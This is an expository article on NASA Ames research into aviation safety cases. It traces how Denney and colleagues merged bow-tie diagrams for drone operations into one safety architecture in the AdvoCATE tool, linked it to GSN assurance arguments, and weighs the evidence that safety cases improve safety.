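# Ewen Denney's safety architectures and bow-tie models in aviation safety cases

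## Up to 2016: safety cases, bow-tie diagrams and a drone operation

A safety architecture is a model of how an operation could end in an accident and of the measures meant to prevent it. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Iain Whiteside developed the idea for aviation at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where they worked for the contractor SGT. It grew out of NASA's plan to fly several small drones at once, some of them out of their pilots' sight, in airspace that other aircraft also use. To get permission for the flights, the team had to write a safety case. They drew much of it as bow-tie diagrams, a common way of showing how hazards lead to accidents. The diagrams were hard to keep consistent with each other, so the team joined them in one model.

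### Safety cases and the missing pilot

A safety case is a documented justification, with evidence, that a system or operation is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A case for flying a drone over Arctic water therefore does not cover flying the same drone over a town. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a safety case to describe the existing system and its environment, the applicant's proposed changes, and the aircraft's capabilities and airworthiness. The case must also contain a hazard analysis, with its assumptions and the level of risk before and after mitigation, and a plan for managing safety from then on.

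Drones needed such documents because federal regulations require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013), a notice on approving drone flights, states that a drone cannot meet this requirement because it has no pilot on board. The FAA normally accepted a visual observer instead, on the ground or in a chase aircraft, who scanned the sky and warned the drone's pilot. An applicant who wanted to rely on something else had to submit a safety case. Standard rules also kept small drones mostly within their pilots' sight, at low altitude and away from people. Denney, Pai and Whiteside explain in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* (2017) that anyone who wanted to fly beyond visual line of sight had to justify the operation's safety to the FAA in the same way.

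Denney and Pai had first gone through this process with MIZOPEX, a 2013 NASA mission that sent drones from Oliktok Point in Alaska to take measurements over the edge of the Arctic sea ice. The weather was too harsh for observers, so the mission used an air-defense radar. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* (2014) explains how Denney, Pai and colleagues determined what the radar had to do. The drones crossed 16 nautical miles of US airspace through a narrow corridor. A drone at the midpoint might need 441 seconds to get out of the way, including 30 seconds for a turn. An intruding aircraft at 250 knots, the worst case they assumed, covers about 31 nautical miles in that time, and they added a margin of one mile. Flight tests then showed that the radar's range was 33 nautical miles instead of the 40.5 in its specification. That was still enough, but it left the radar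 operator less time to judge whether an intruder would cross the corridor, so the team mostly confined transits to periods when the sky was clear. The FAA approved the safety case.

### An argument about a battery

The MIZOPEX paper argued that the FAA's format asked for a collection of evidence but often left implicit the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. It proposed adding an assurance argument, which is an explicit chain of reasoning that links a safety claim to the evidence for it.

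Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six kinds of node. A goal is a claim, a strategy is a way of breaking a claim into smaller ones, and a solution is an item of evidence. Context, assumption and justification nodes record what the claims and strategies depend on. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2017) gives a small example about a drone's lithium-polymer battery system. The top goal is that the system tolerates failures acceptably, and a context node points to an analysis of how the battery can fail. Two strategies support the goal.

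The first strategy takes the identified failure modes one at a time, with a justification node stating that together they characterize how the battery fails. For short circuits, the argument has a goal that the design has eliminated them, supported by a solution node that refers to the results of a short-circuit analysis. For thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself faster than it can shed the heat, there is a goal but no evidence, and a small diamond marks the gap. The second strategy is redundancy, and its branch also has a diamond. It includes the assumption that the redundant systems fail independently, because a spare battery helps little if one fault can disable both.

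So the argument is unfinished, and readers can see that the work on thermal runaway is missing. In a written report with the same contents, they could easily overlook that gap in an appendix.

Denney and Pai, in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* (2015), applied the notation to an unmanned helicopter of up to 1,000 pounds, initially intended for precision agriculture. They began with tables of hazards, arranged the hazards and the measures against them in a bow-tie diagram, and then rewrote the safety reasoning as GSN arguments. They labeled the bow-tie step an "abstract safety architecture", so the term predates the formal model of that name.

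### The drone trials as bow-tie diagrams

The idea developed further through a drone operation in NASA's work on UAS Traffic Management (UTM), a largely automated air traffic service for drones at low altitude. To test the service, NASA planned increasingly complex flights with a fleet of small fixed-wing and rotary-wing drones, some within sight of their pilots and others beyond it.

The flights had to stay inside an operating range, a defined block of uncontrolled airspace in California's Central Valley with a ceiling of 700 feet above the ground. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) identifies the site as Crows Landing airfield. Few people lived beneath the range, but the area included buildings, power lines, railroads and road traffic. Several small airports were nearby. Some local light aircraft flew without working transponders, which make an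 aircraft visible to air traffic control at low altitude, and agricultural planes were known to cross the range.

A bow-tie diagram covers one hazard and one top event. A hazard is a normal activity or condition that can cause harm if people lose control over it. In the trials, hazard H1 is drones flying beyond visual line of sight within the operating range, which was the purpose of the exercise. The top event is the undesired state that follows when people lose that control. For H1, one top event is a loss of safe separation between a drone and a crewed aircraft (E4), before any collision has happened.

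Threats, the possible causes of the top event, go on the left of the diagram. They include an airborne intrusion (E3), in which a crewed aircraft enters the range, and an airborne excursion (E1), in which a drone leaves it. Consequences go on the right, and the most important here is a midair collision (E7). Each path from a threat through the top event to a consequence is one scenario that the safety case must cover.

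Barriers sit along these paths. Each barrier is a group of controls, or individual measures, that together perform one safety function. Barriers to the left of the top event help prevent it, and those to the right help recover from it before anyone gets hurt. The trials had three barriers between the intrusion (E3) and the loss of separation (E4): avoidance maneuvers, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures. The controls in the emergency procedures include notifying air traffic control and broadcasting on the radio frequency that local pilots share. Earlier on the path, ground-based surveillance was used to detect approaching aircraft early. A barrier called "piloting safety actions" appears on both sides of E4, with different controls on each side. Bow-tie diagrams can also show escalation factors, such as bad weather, which weaken a control, and a second layer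 of barriers against those factors. Denney and colleagues leave that layer out of their published examples, but they do include an estimate of each barrier's integrity for calculating risk.

The team also had measures against the causes of an intrusion, so they drew a second diagram for H1 with E3 as its top event. They drew a third for a different hazard, H2, in which crewed aircraft without working transponders fly in the traffic pattern of a nearby airport (the circuit that pilots follow when they take off or land). These aircraft start outside the operating range, but so close that if one turned the wrong way, the drone crew would have little time to react. A drone that strayed out of the range toward them could also cause a collision.

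| Diagram | Hazard | Top event | Some of the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation | H1 | E4, loss of safe separation | Threats: E1, airborne excursion; E3, airborne intrusion. Consequence: E7, midair collision |
| Intrusion | H1 | E3, airborne intrusion | Threat: E2, drone crew lacks situational awareness. Consequences: E4, loss of safe separation; E6, drone collides with the ground |
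| Traffic pattern | H2 | E3, airborne intrusion | Threats: E2, as above; E8, a threat specific to H2 |

These three diagrams are abbreviated fragments. Denney and colleagues say that the diagrams in the real safety case are much larger and that the published ones omit some of the barriers.

### What the FAA approved

The safety case that went to the FAA used bow-tie diagrams for the key risk assessments. Clothier and colleagues report that it included assurance arguments only for the critical barriers, where the regulator wanted more assurance that the barrier was fit for its purpose. These barriers were surveillance and avoidance, which replaced a pilot's sight and reactions. Denney and Pai (2017), in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, outline the surveillance argument. It had to establish that the equipment could detect and track intruders, even in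 the radar's blind cone directly overhead, and that the display gave the crew an adequate picture of the traffic.

NASA needed and obtained the FAA's approval, in the form of a certificate of waiver or authorization. Drone projects of this kind also had to satisfy NASA's own boards for airworthiness, flight readiness and mission readiness, according to *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* (2018), a conference abstract about the team's safety cases. The FAA approved an operation at a specified place and with specified precautions. It did not certify bow-tie diagrams or the team's methods in general. Denney and colleagues say that their models and some of their new techniques were "instrumental" in winning approval, but that is the applicants' view of why the regulator agreed.

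In their 2017 paper they also wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first approved safety case for flying several small drones truly beyond visual line of sight over sparsely populated US land, in airspace not set apart for them. Later that year Denney and Pai called it the first approved civil safety case for using ground-based detection and avoidance to fly beyond visual line of sight in US airspace. In his 2024 slides, Denney shortened this to the first such flight that the FAA had approved in the national airspace. The shorter versions are harder to defend because MIZOPEX had already used ground-based radar in US airspace, and the 2024 slides list it among the team's safety cases for flight beyond visual line of sight. The original wording avoids that problem because it specifies several drones and sparsely populated land.

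### The trouble with separate diagrams

Engineers usually draw a separate bow-tie diagram for each top event of each hazard. In the trials, this meant that E3 was a threat in one diagram and the top event in two others, while E4 was a top event in one and a consequence in another. All of these roles are correct, because whether an event counts as a cause or an outcome depends on which part of the chain the diagram shows. But when the diagrams are drawn separately, someone has to remember that E3 is the same event in each of them.

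The barriers cause the same difficulty. The stretch from E3 to E4 appears in both diagrams for H1 and must have the same three barriers in each, since the aircraft, the crew and the danger are the same. But safety analysis goes through many drafts. An earlier version of the traffic-pattern diagram had separate barriers for notifying air traffic control and broadcasting to local pilots, which the team later merged into the emergency procedures. Those procedures also appear in the other diagrams, so an engineer who makes such a change by hand has to find every copy and alter it in the same way. If the engineer misses one, the safety case will describe the same precaution inconsistently.

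Risk estimates can also be wrong. Both H1 and H2 can lead to an intrusion, but each diagram includes only the causes of its own hazard. A reader who looks up the risk of E3 in only one diagram will get a figure that is too low.

The diagrams also have to match things outside the safety case. A procedure in a bow-tie diagram corresponds to a document that a crew member consults during the flight, and a radar in the diagram corresponds to a real radar. Denney and colleagues warn that a mismatch can become as dangerous as the hazards themselves, and cite the official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

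The regulators using the diagrams wanted to see how the barriers worked together and how much they reduced the risk. They only occasionally asked for details of particular controls, such as the radar. The people taking part in the operation were more concerned with their own duties. Neither group could find what it needed in one place, because the relevant details were spread across many diagrams.

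Denney and colleagues do not report how many inconsistencies they found or how many hours they lost to them, so their word is the only evidence of how serious the problem was in practice. It is easier to check that the problem exists, because even the three short diagrams they published repeat events and barriers. They knew of no bow-tie software that dealt with it, including commercial packages such as BowTieXP.

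## 2016–2017: joining separate bow-tie diagrams in one model

To keep the diagrams consistent, Denney's team stored each event and barrier once and had software draw the bow-tie diagrams from that store. Denney and Pai introduced the idea in a 2016 conference paper, *Architecting a Safety Case for UAS Flight Operations* (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems, or drones), which treated a safety architecture as a composition of related bow-tie diagrams. Two more conference papers followed in September 2017. *Modeling the Safety Architecture of UAS Flight Operations*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, gave a formal definition, and *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* described the software.

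The 2017 definition instead starts with one graph for each hazard, and every bow-tie diagram is a piece of one of those graphs.

### Building the definition

The definition begins with the safety signature, the shared list of events, barriers and controls from which engineers build all the diagrams. The signature also records the single barrier that each control belongs to. An airborne intrusion (E3) appears in the list once, however many diagrams include it, so an engineer can reword its description in one place.

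The list has no order. For each hazard, engineers therefore connect the relevant events and barriers in a controlled event structure, a directed graph without cycles. Its arrows represent order in time. With the barriers left out, the published fragments for hazard H1, drones flying beyond visual line of sight, include these links:

- E2 (drone crew lacks situational awareness) → E3 (airborne intrusion)
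- E3 → E4 (loss of safe separation)
- E3 → E6 (drone collides with the ground)
- E1 (airborne excursion) → E4
- E4 → E7 (midair collision)

Each node in the graph is one occurrence of an event or barrier from the signature. A barrier can occur in several places, with different controls and a different integrity in each, because it may work better against one threat than against another. The graph can also be unfinished. Engineers can include a barrier that has no controls yet if they know they need protection there but have not decided what it will be.

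The formal definition also covers escalation factors, which the software paper leaves aside. In Denney and colleagues' example, a loss of voice communication would stop the drone crew from warning air traffic control or other pilots. Protections against this loss include redundant radios and management of the radio spectrum to limit interference. The definition treats an escalation factor as an event that leads to a barrier, with its own protective barriers between the two.

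A safety architecture consists of the signature and a controlled event structure for each hazard. The order of events must be consistent across these graphs. If an intrusion leads to a loss of separation in the graph for H1, the graph for H2 cannot show the loss of separation leading to the intrusion. The barriers may differ between graphs, because each hazard is a different context in which the same event may call for different precautions.

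The formula for this agreement compares the graphs two at a time. Denney and colleagues take it to mean, in effect, that the combined graph has no cycles, but pairwise agreement does not guarantee that. Suppose one hazard's graph has event A before B, another has B before C, and a third has C before A. No two of these graphs conflict, but all three together form a cycle. The drone example contains no such cycle, and checking the combined graph directly would detect any cycles.

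### Choosing the top event

AdvoCATE, the NASA Ames software tool in which the team builds safety cases, draws a bow-tie diagram starting from an event the engineer has chosen. It follows the graph in both directions until it reaches the first event on each path, and includes the barriers it passes.

If the engineer chooses E3, the path to the left stops at E2, which is the threat. The paths to the right stop at E4 and E6, which are the consequences. If the engineer chooses E4 instead, the paths to the left stop at E1 and E3, and the path to the right stops at E7. E2 is no longer in the diagram because E3 is between it and E4.

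| Event | Role when E3 is the top event | Role when E4 is the top event |
|---|---|---|
| E1, airborne excursion | Not shown | Threat |
| E2, crew lacks situational awareness | Threat | Not shown |
| E3, airborne intrusion | Top event | Threat |
| E4, loss of safe separation | Consequence | Top event |
| E6, drone collides with the ground | Consequence | Not shown |
| E7, midair collision | Not shown | Consequence |

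The graph is the same in both cases. The model does not store "threat" and "consequence" as properties of an event, or "prevention" and "recovery" as properties of a barrier, because these labels describe positions relative to the chosen event. The three barriers between E3 and E4 are recovery barriers in the diagram for E3 and prevention barriers in the diagram for E4. Denney and colleagues describe the two diagrams as "a moving window on a single event chain".

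The formal definition of a bow-tie diagram allows more than AdvoCATE draws. It requires a top event with at least one threat and one consequence, and every other event must come before or after the top event. A diagram may therefore continue past the first events on either side of the top event. A diagram is maximal if it contains everything that comes before or after the top event. The maximal diagram for E3 includes the midair collision.

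Denney and colleagues prove that a hazard's graph is equivalent to a set of mutually consistent bow-tie diagrams with different top events. In the proof, they choose the top events by comparing which other events each one is connected to, in either direction. In the fragment for H1, E3 is connected to everything except E1, and E4 is connected to everything except E6. Each of the other events has only connections that E3 or E4 also has. Two maximal diagrams, one for E3 and one for E4, therefore cover the whole fragment, and these are the top events the team had used for H1. The theorem is also why they consider the 2016 and 2017 definitions essentially equivalent, although the later one is slightly more permissive.

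### Editing the model through its diagrams

In model-driven development, engineers keep a structured model as the master copy and use software to generate other material from it. AdvoCATE's bow-tie diagrams are editable views of the stored model. If an engineer adds a control between E3 and E4 in one diagram, AdvoCATE changes the graph, and the control also appears in the other diagram.

Engineers can begin with one bow-tie diagram instead of drawing the graph first, then make one of the diagram's threats the top event of a new diagram. AdvoCATE adds the old top event to the new diagram as a consequence, along with the barriers between the two events. The engineers then look for earlier causes while the software assembles the graph in the background. They can also edit the graph directly or change many controls at once in a table. By 2022, they could also reuse events in the hazard log, a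 table of hazards with their causes and effects. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) describes functions for adding an existing event to the log as a cause or an effect.

Denney and colleagues define views generally, with the bow-tie diagram as one example. A view specification lists the types of node and link that can appear and which types of node each link can join. It also has a query for each type, which finds the matching items in the model. AdvoCATE runs the queries from a starting item, the root. For a bow-tie diagram, the root is an event. One query returns the root as the top event, another follows the links backward to find the threats, and another finds the hazard whose graph contains the event.

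A transformation turns one safety architecture into another. It maps every event, barrier and control to its replacement or replacements, under two conditions:

- If a control belonged to a barrier, the control's replacement must belong to one of that barrier's replacements.
- If one node led directly to another, every replacement for the earlier node must still lead to some replacement for the later one, though other nodes may now lie between them.

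The authors intend the definition as a basis for proving that a large change leaves the model well formed. They compare transformations to refactoring, in which programmers use a tool to restructure code because doing it by hand is tedious and error-prone.

Merging barriers, as the team did for the emergency procedures, is a simple transformation. It leaves the events and controls unchanged and assigns the controls of both old barriers to a new one. The new barrier replaces the old ones throughout the graph, so the engineer no longer has to search for copies.

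To split a barrier, the engineer divides its controls into two groups in a dialog box. In the traffic-pattern diagram, the path from E8 to E3 has two barriers labeled "ground-based surveillance", created by a split. One consists of a visual observer and the other of a radar. The authors regard the two as independent, which is a reason to count them as separate layers of protection. However, the split does not make them independent. If the observer knew where to look only because of the radar display, the diagram would still show two barriers, but they would provide less protection than it suggests.

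### Splitting a loss of separation

Engineers can also split events. E4, the loss of safe separation, ranges from two aircraft being closer than they should be to two nearly hitting each other. Denney and colleagues split it into a loss of well-clear separation (E4₁), where the aircraft no longer keep a comfortable distance, followed by a near midair collision (E4₂). The original threats, E1 and E3, stay with E4₁, and the midair collision becomes a consequence of E4₂. Both new events still lead to the collision, so the transformation preserves the order of events.

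The split is meant to distinguish two moments at which someone could still react. For example, before an automatic collision-avoidance system on the drone began a maneuver, it would need an alert that the aircraft were no longer well clear. The original diagram treated the two moments as one event, so it had nothing between them. After the split, AdvoCATE warns that the link from E4₁ to E4₂ has no controls.

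The warning identifies a gap in the model, and the engineers have to decide whether they forgot to include an existing precaution or the operation has none. The example shows how a more detailed description of an accident can raise a question that a less detailed one hid. It does not show that the approved flights lacked a protection they needed, because the authors discuss onboard collision avoidance only as something that might be available.

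In that example the new events follow one another, but engineers can also split an event into two unconnected ones. A midair collision inside the operating range differs from one after a drone has strayed outside it. The authors suggest splitting E7 this way and attaching the collision outside the range to H2.

### Checking for missing, repeated and bypassed barriers

The warning about E4 came from a check for event chains without a barrier or control. Another check detects when the same control appears twice on one path. If a control has failed to prevent a loss of separation, the crew should not rely on it to recover from that loss. AdvoCATE marks the repeated controls on the diagram.

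Bypassed barriers are harder to spot because each diagram may look reasonable on its own. Suppose that in one diagram an intrusion gets past surveillance and leads to a further event before reaching the avoidance maneuvers, while another diagram connects the intrusion directly to those maneuvers. When the software combines them, the graph contains a path that bypasses surveillance. This matters if the later barrier depends on the earlier one, since a crew cannot steer a drone away from an aircraft that nobody has detected. Denney and colleagues write that the engineers must then either add an independent barrier to the paths or look for a threat that one of the diagrams omits.

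The software paper describes a related problem, in which a failure of some of a barrier's controls makes its other controls ineffective later on the same path. The piloting safety actions in the team's diagram for E4 could have this problem. No control is repeated, but if the actions before the top event failed because the pilot had lost contact with the drone, the actions after it might fail for the same reason.

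The formal paper adds a check for conflicting outcomes. If the same threat gets past the same barriers in two diagrams but leads to different events, one diagram may lack a barrier or an event. Both diagrams may also be correct if they describe the same chain at different levels of detail, so AdvoCATE allows many questionable structures and attaches warnings to them. It does not allow loops or contradictory orders of events.

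### Views for builders, regulators and crews

AdvoCATE can produce different views of the model for the regulators and for the people taking part in the operation.

The barrier view collects the controls that belong to one barrier, the threats it acts against, and the consequences if it fails. For ground-based surveillance, it draws on both H1 and H2. The engineers who build the surveillance system can use this view as an outline specification, and a regulator can use it to see what the new equipment is for. Another view simplifies a bow-tie diagram by showing the barriers without their controls. The team found it useful for explaining its precautions briefly and assessing risk quickly.

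The event view shows one event under every hazard in which it occurs. For E3, an intrusion, it puts the causes under H1 next to those under H2, so a reader is less likely to overlook either set. It does not by itself give the total risk of an intrusion, because the model stores likelihoods separately in each hazard's graph.

For the crew view, engineers assign controls to people or systems, such as the mission manager or the pilot in command. AdvoCATE then produces a table of the barriers each crew role is responsible for and the threats those barriers address. The team could use the table to help write operating procedures and checklists. In 2017 the team was still planning to generate the checklists automatically, so someone had to make sure that the documents the crew carried matched the model.

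### Limits and commercial alternatives

The checks apply only to what engineers have put in the model. If nobody had thought about aircraft in a nearby traffic pattern, there would be no graph for H2, and the diagrams for H1 could still pass every check. A missing threat within H1 could also go unnoticed. The check for missing barriers is similarly limited, because even a barrier that works badly removes the warning. The authors use assurance arguments to justify the claims that they have identified enough threats and that the barriers are fit for purpose.

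Neither 2017 paper compares teams working with and without AdvoCATE, so the evidence that its functions are useful comes from the authors' experience with their own safety cases and from examples that a reader can follow. The authors planned to make the software update its views and checks incrementally so that it could handle larger models.

Commercial tools could already link bow-tie diagrams, a practice known as chaining. Denney and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is loosely related to theirs, but object that, as far as they knew, chaining had no rules about which diagrams were compatible, so engineers could combine legitimate diagrams into a faulty structure.

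Wolters Kluwer's *Chaining bowties*, a guide for users of the BowTieXP software, explains how to join separate diagrams. An engineer finds a threat that needs more investigation and creates a new diagram with that threat as its top event. The new diagram should contain only earlier threats, with no consequences on the right. The engineer then moves the barriers that act before the threat from the original diagram to the new one. The guide advises against chaining by default, because the extra detail makes the diagrams harder to communicate.

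This method avoids some duplication by giving each diagram its own part of the chain, but it fits the drone trials less well. An intrusion can lead to a drone hitting the ground (E6) without any loss of separation, and a diagram that shows only the causes of the intrusion cannot include E6. In AdvoCATE, the diagram for E3 shows both causes and consequences, and the model contains the part it shares with the diagram for E4 only once.

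As far as the authors knew in 2017, commercial tools also lacked bow-tie views and checks of the diagrams' properties. That description is too broad for later software. CGE Risk's *BowTieXP Software Manual* (2021) lists quality checks and overview reports for individual barriers and job titles, which serve some of the same purposes as AdvoCATE's checks and its barrier and crew views. Because the manual dates from 2021, it does not show that the claim was wrong in 2017. The tools differ more clearly in how they connect diagrams. Chaining links diagrams that engineers have drawn separately, whereas AdvoCATE draws them from a common graph and enforces a consistent order of events.

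## 2017–2019: connecting the model to assurance arguments

A safety architecture shows which barriers are meant to reduce which risks, but the reasons for trusting those barriers belong in an assurance argument. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* describes the arguments as a qualitative justification of safety and the architecture as a quantitative basis for assessing risk.

Engineers need both the assurance argument and the safety architecture when something goes wrong. Suppose tests show that a surveillance radar misses some small aircraft. Engineers can use the argument to trace which claims relied on the radar, but they cannot tell from it how much more likely a collision has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, find this weakness in earlier proposals for checking arguments against measurements, including one of their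 own. The architecture helps because its risk model relates the probability of an accident to the integrity of each barrier.

AdvoCATE stores the architecture and the arguments together, along with logs of hazards, requirements and evidence, and engineers can move from a bow-tie diagram to the related argument. In 2017, Clothier and colleagues proposed a way of organizing the arguments. Denney's team returned to the architecture's place in the safety case in *The Role of Safety Architectures in Aviation Safety Cases*, a 2019 article in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*.

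### The five tiers

Reece Clothier, of Boeing's research arm in Brisbane, had used bow-tie diagrams in drone safety cases in Australia, and Denney and Pai had done the same in the United States. In their joint paper, they call the combination of bow-tie diagrams and structured arguments a risk-informed safety case.

The safety case starts from safety objectives. The work concentrates on acceptable risk, but a regulator may have other objectives. Australian defense aviation, for example, requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which includes following a hierarchy of controls that ranks precautions by how they reduce risk. An applicant could meet a numerical risk target and still fail this requirement.

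Below the objectives are five tiers. Each has a main subject and a list of further qualities that make the main claim more believable.

| Tier | Subject | Some of the further qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole case | All hazards and all their consequences | Coverage, independence of threats |
| 2. Profile of risks | Every scenario for one hazard, or every route to one consequence | Coverage, independence of scenarios |
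| 3. Individual risks | One scenario and the barriers along it | Depth, independence, preference for prevention |
| 4. Barriers | Whether one barrier is fit for its purpose | Depth and independence of its controls |
| 5. Controls | Whether one control does its job | Reliability, availability, verifiability |

Coverage means that the engineers have left out nothing relevant. Depth is the number of layers of protection. The preference for prevention means favoring barriers that act before the top event over those that act after it.

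At the second tier, engineers can argue hazard by hazard, following the separate bow-tie diagrams, or they can take one consequence and argue about everything that leads to it. Clothier and colleagues take the second approach in their drone example. It suits a safety architecture well because both hazards in the trials, H1 and H2, can lead to a collision.

### From collision risk to a radar

Their example comes from the drone trials in California. At tier 1, the claim that the operation is safe rests on claims about its consequences, namely that the risks of a midair collision and of a drone hitting the ground are both acceptable. A related claim covers implementation, because a sound plan is of little use if the team builds the system badly.

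The collision claim becomes the top of the tier 2 argument. To support it, the engineers argue that they have made each credible scenario leading to a collision less likely. The architecture can supply the list of scenarios, but someone still has to justify leaving out any others.

At tier 3 the argument divides into two branches. One cites as evidence a probability calculation that uses the architecture's numbers to combine the likelihood of each threat with the integrity of the barriers against it. The other goes through the threats and explains what each barrier contributes. If the threat is an airborne intruder, surveillance warns the crew early enough, and avoidance maneuvers are one of two redundant means of keeping the drones away from it. The second branch matters because a calculation can be arithmetically correct but use a higher integrity value than the equipment achieves.

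The claim in Tier 4 is that the surveillance barrier's equipment delivers the service the crew needs, which is to detect and track both cooperative aircraft, whose transponders report them, and non-cooperative ones. The engineers break that requirement into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

Tier 5 covers a single control, the ground-based radar, and the published argument is about whether that control is verifiable. A control is verifiable if a person or a tool can check that it is working or that the team has implemented it correctly. The Alaskan mission shows why verifiability is worth arguing for, because without flight tests of its radar, the claim of early warning would have relied on the wrong range.

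This tier covers other qualities besides verifiability, and a control can have some of them without the others. For example, a reliable control that works only in daylight is unavailable on a night flight, so it gives no protection even though it has not failed. Functional integrity here means the probability that a control either completes its function without an undetected error or warns the crew in time not to rely on it. Resilience is the ability to keep working in a degraded state and recover, while a fail-safe control limits the harm when it fails.

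The lower tiers depend heavily on the operation. Clothier and colleagues compare the trials with an Australian operation in which Queensland Gas Company used a ScanEagle drone to inspect wells and pipelines from 1,200 to 1,500 feet. Ground radar was probably impractical over such a large inspection area. The claim about midair collisions would be much the same in both safety cases, but the argument about the radar would not apply to the Australian one.

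### Independence of surveillance and avoidance

Clothier and colleagues treat two barriers as statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The usual calculation of residual risk assumes this independence, so they give a separate argument for the surveillance and avoidance barriers.

The argument has four complementary lines of reasoning, including the management of common failures, diversity of implementation and diversity of data. In a hypothetical common failure, the loss of one generator cuts power to both the radar and the radio link to the drones. Diversity of implementation means building the barriers differently, so that one design flaw is less likely to defeat both. Diversity of data protects against the same bad information misleading two pieces of equipment that are otherwise working properly.

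These are good reasons to think that one fault will not disable both barriers. They do not quite establish independence as defined, because avoidance relies on warnings from surveillance. If nobody detects an intruder, both barriers fail, however diverse the equipment is.

A narrower claim, that the maneuver's chance of success does not depend on the radar once the crew has a warning, may well be true. But both barriers then have to work to prevent a collision, which makes them two steps of a single protection instead of two layers. The original claim is easier to defend if something other than the radar can also trigger the maneuver, such as a visual observer or a radio call from the other pilot.

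Independence also matters among the controls inside a barrier. Clothier and colleagues warn that counting controls does not show that a barrier is reliable, because many of them may fail together. A bow-tie diagram can help engineers spot this, since two controls that share an escalation factor, such as bad weather, are not fully independent.

### Where an argument is worth the effort

The drone safety case that the FAA approved did not use the five tiers. Clothier and colleagues developed the tiered scheme from their experience of writing large safety cases, and planned to use it as a guide for later ones. For the approved case, the team submitted bow-tie diagrams with arguments for a few critical barriers, so the approval is evidence only that a regulator would accept that combination.

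They also don't recommend writing out all five tiers for everything. A single argument could cover the whole safety system, but they had found it more useful in practice to concentrate on the parts where people particularly need assurance. Examples are a scenario that depends on a single barrier and a claim of independence, since much of the risk calculation depends on such claims. Arguments also help where numbers are hard to get.

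When there is enough data, measurement may serve better than an argument. Clothier and colleagues apply this to reliability, availability and integrity. For example, if a team has good records of how often a radar is out of service, a long chain of claims about its availability adds little to those records. Clothier and colleagues had not worked out exactly when engineers should use arguments, and they planned to study how to match the effort to the risk.

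This leaves a fair amount to judgment. The quantities that most need an argument often have little data behind them. An argument cannot replace the missing data, but engineers can use it to show a regulator what they are assuming instead.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

All of this takes time and money that a team could spend on other precautions. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three are insiders who worked at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety arguments took place, and Habli had published with Denney and Pai.

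The main review they found, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. The literature contained very little systematic testing, and they considered reports of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Safety cases also face serious objections. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that supports their argument, and some critics think detailed standards for each industry would be a better use of the effort.

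Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Few safety activities of any kind have good evidence of effectiveness, because accidents are rare and no company wants to pay for the same assurance work twice. They therefore ask whether a safety case is better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. They sketch a study of airborne software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log and the documents required by the software standard DO-178C. Researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how the software contributed to hazards, and then whether the software caused fewer safety events over five years of operation.

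They also ask anyone who proposes a new method to explain how it is supposed to work. For a safety architecture, the explanation might be that drawing the diagrams from one model exposes inconsistencies and missing barriers, engineers notice these and either change the operation or justify leaving it alone, and dangerous events then become rarer. The examples in the 2017 papers on the architecture support the first step, but the papers do not test the later ones.

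The drone trials were a real operation with a real regulator, and Habli and colleagues value case studies in their natural setting above invented examples. But the FAA's approval does not show that the method made the flights safer. The absence of midair collisions would also be weak evidence, because a few flights over a thinly populated area would probably avoid one under many different methods.

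Denney's team can best defend its work with a more modest claim. An explicit argument lets a reviewer find the missing evidence about a battery or question whether two barriers are independent, and a consistent model saves the reviewer from comparing dozens of diagrams by hand. These benefits are plausible, and a study could measure them without waiting for accidents.

### Andromeda, which starts from the components

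Retouniotis, Papadopoulos and Sorokos (2025), in *Andromeda*, also connect safety cases to models, but they start from an engineer's model of a system's components and how each can fail. The software then works out the smallest combinations of failures that cause each hazard and generates a GSN argument from a template.

That argument uses development assurance levels throughout, which are grades from A to E that set how rigorously a team must develop and check part of an aircraft. In the example, a wheel-brake system based on the Boeing 787's, losing all ability to slow down is catastrophic and gets level A. Losing the automatic brake gets level C, because the pilots can brake by hand. If a hazard occurs only when several components fail together, the aviation guidelines allow lower levels for some of them, and Andromeda searches for the cheapest permitted combination. The argument then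 includes the claim that the levels are suitable for the hazards.

Retouniotis and colleagues compare their method with the 2017 software paper by Denney and colleagues, which they criticize for concentrating on small drones, showing no completed argument and giving no sign that the software generates arguments automatically. These criticisms may be fair to that paper, but they understate what the wider work had achieved. Clothier and colleagues published arguments for the same drone trials in the same year, and Retouniotis and colleagues themselves describe a 2016 paper in which Denney and Pai used AdvoCATE to generate arguments from patterns.

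The difference in starting point is more important. Many of the events in the drone trials are not component failures. A local pilot who flies into the operating range may have a sound aircraft, and one of the precautions is a radio call. A safety architecture can easily represent both the intrusion and the call. Andromeda is better suited to a brake system, where the engineers know the parts and need to decide how much rigor to apply to each one.

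Its evaluation has some of the weaknesses that Habli and colleagues describe. Retouniotis and colleagues reported their own experience, then gave the tool to engineers with an average of five to seven years in reliability work and interviewed them informally. The engineers' reactions were mostly positive, but they concerned the tool's usefulness, and the evaluation did not measure whether it made a system safer.

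The saving in labor is easier to see. Andromeda generated thousands of argument nodes in a few seconds from the brake example and its supporting systems, which had more than 150 elements. Retouniotis and colleagues estimate that doing this by hand would take several person-days. Habli and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit of a safety case may come from that manual work, because it makes engineers think about their system. Andromeda's argument will still be wrong if an engineer enters the wrong failure data, and Retouniotis and colleagues say that people must scrutinize and improve the generated argument before it goes to a regulator.

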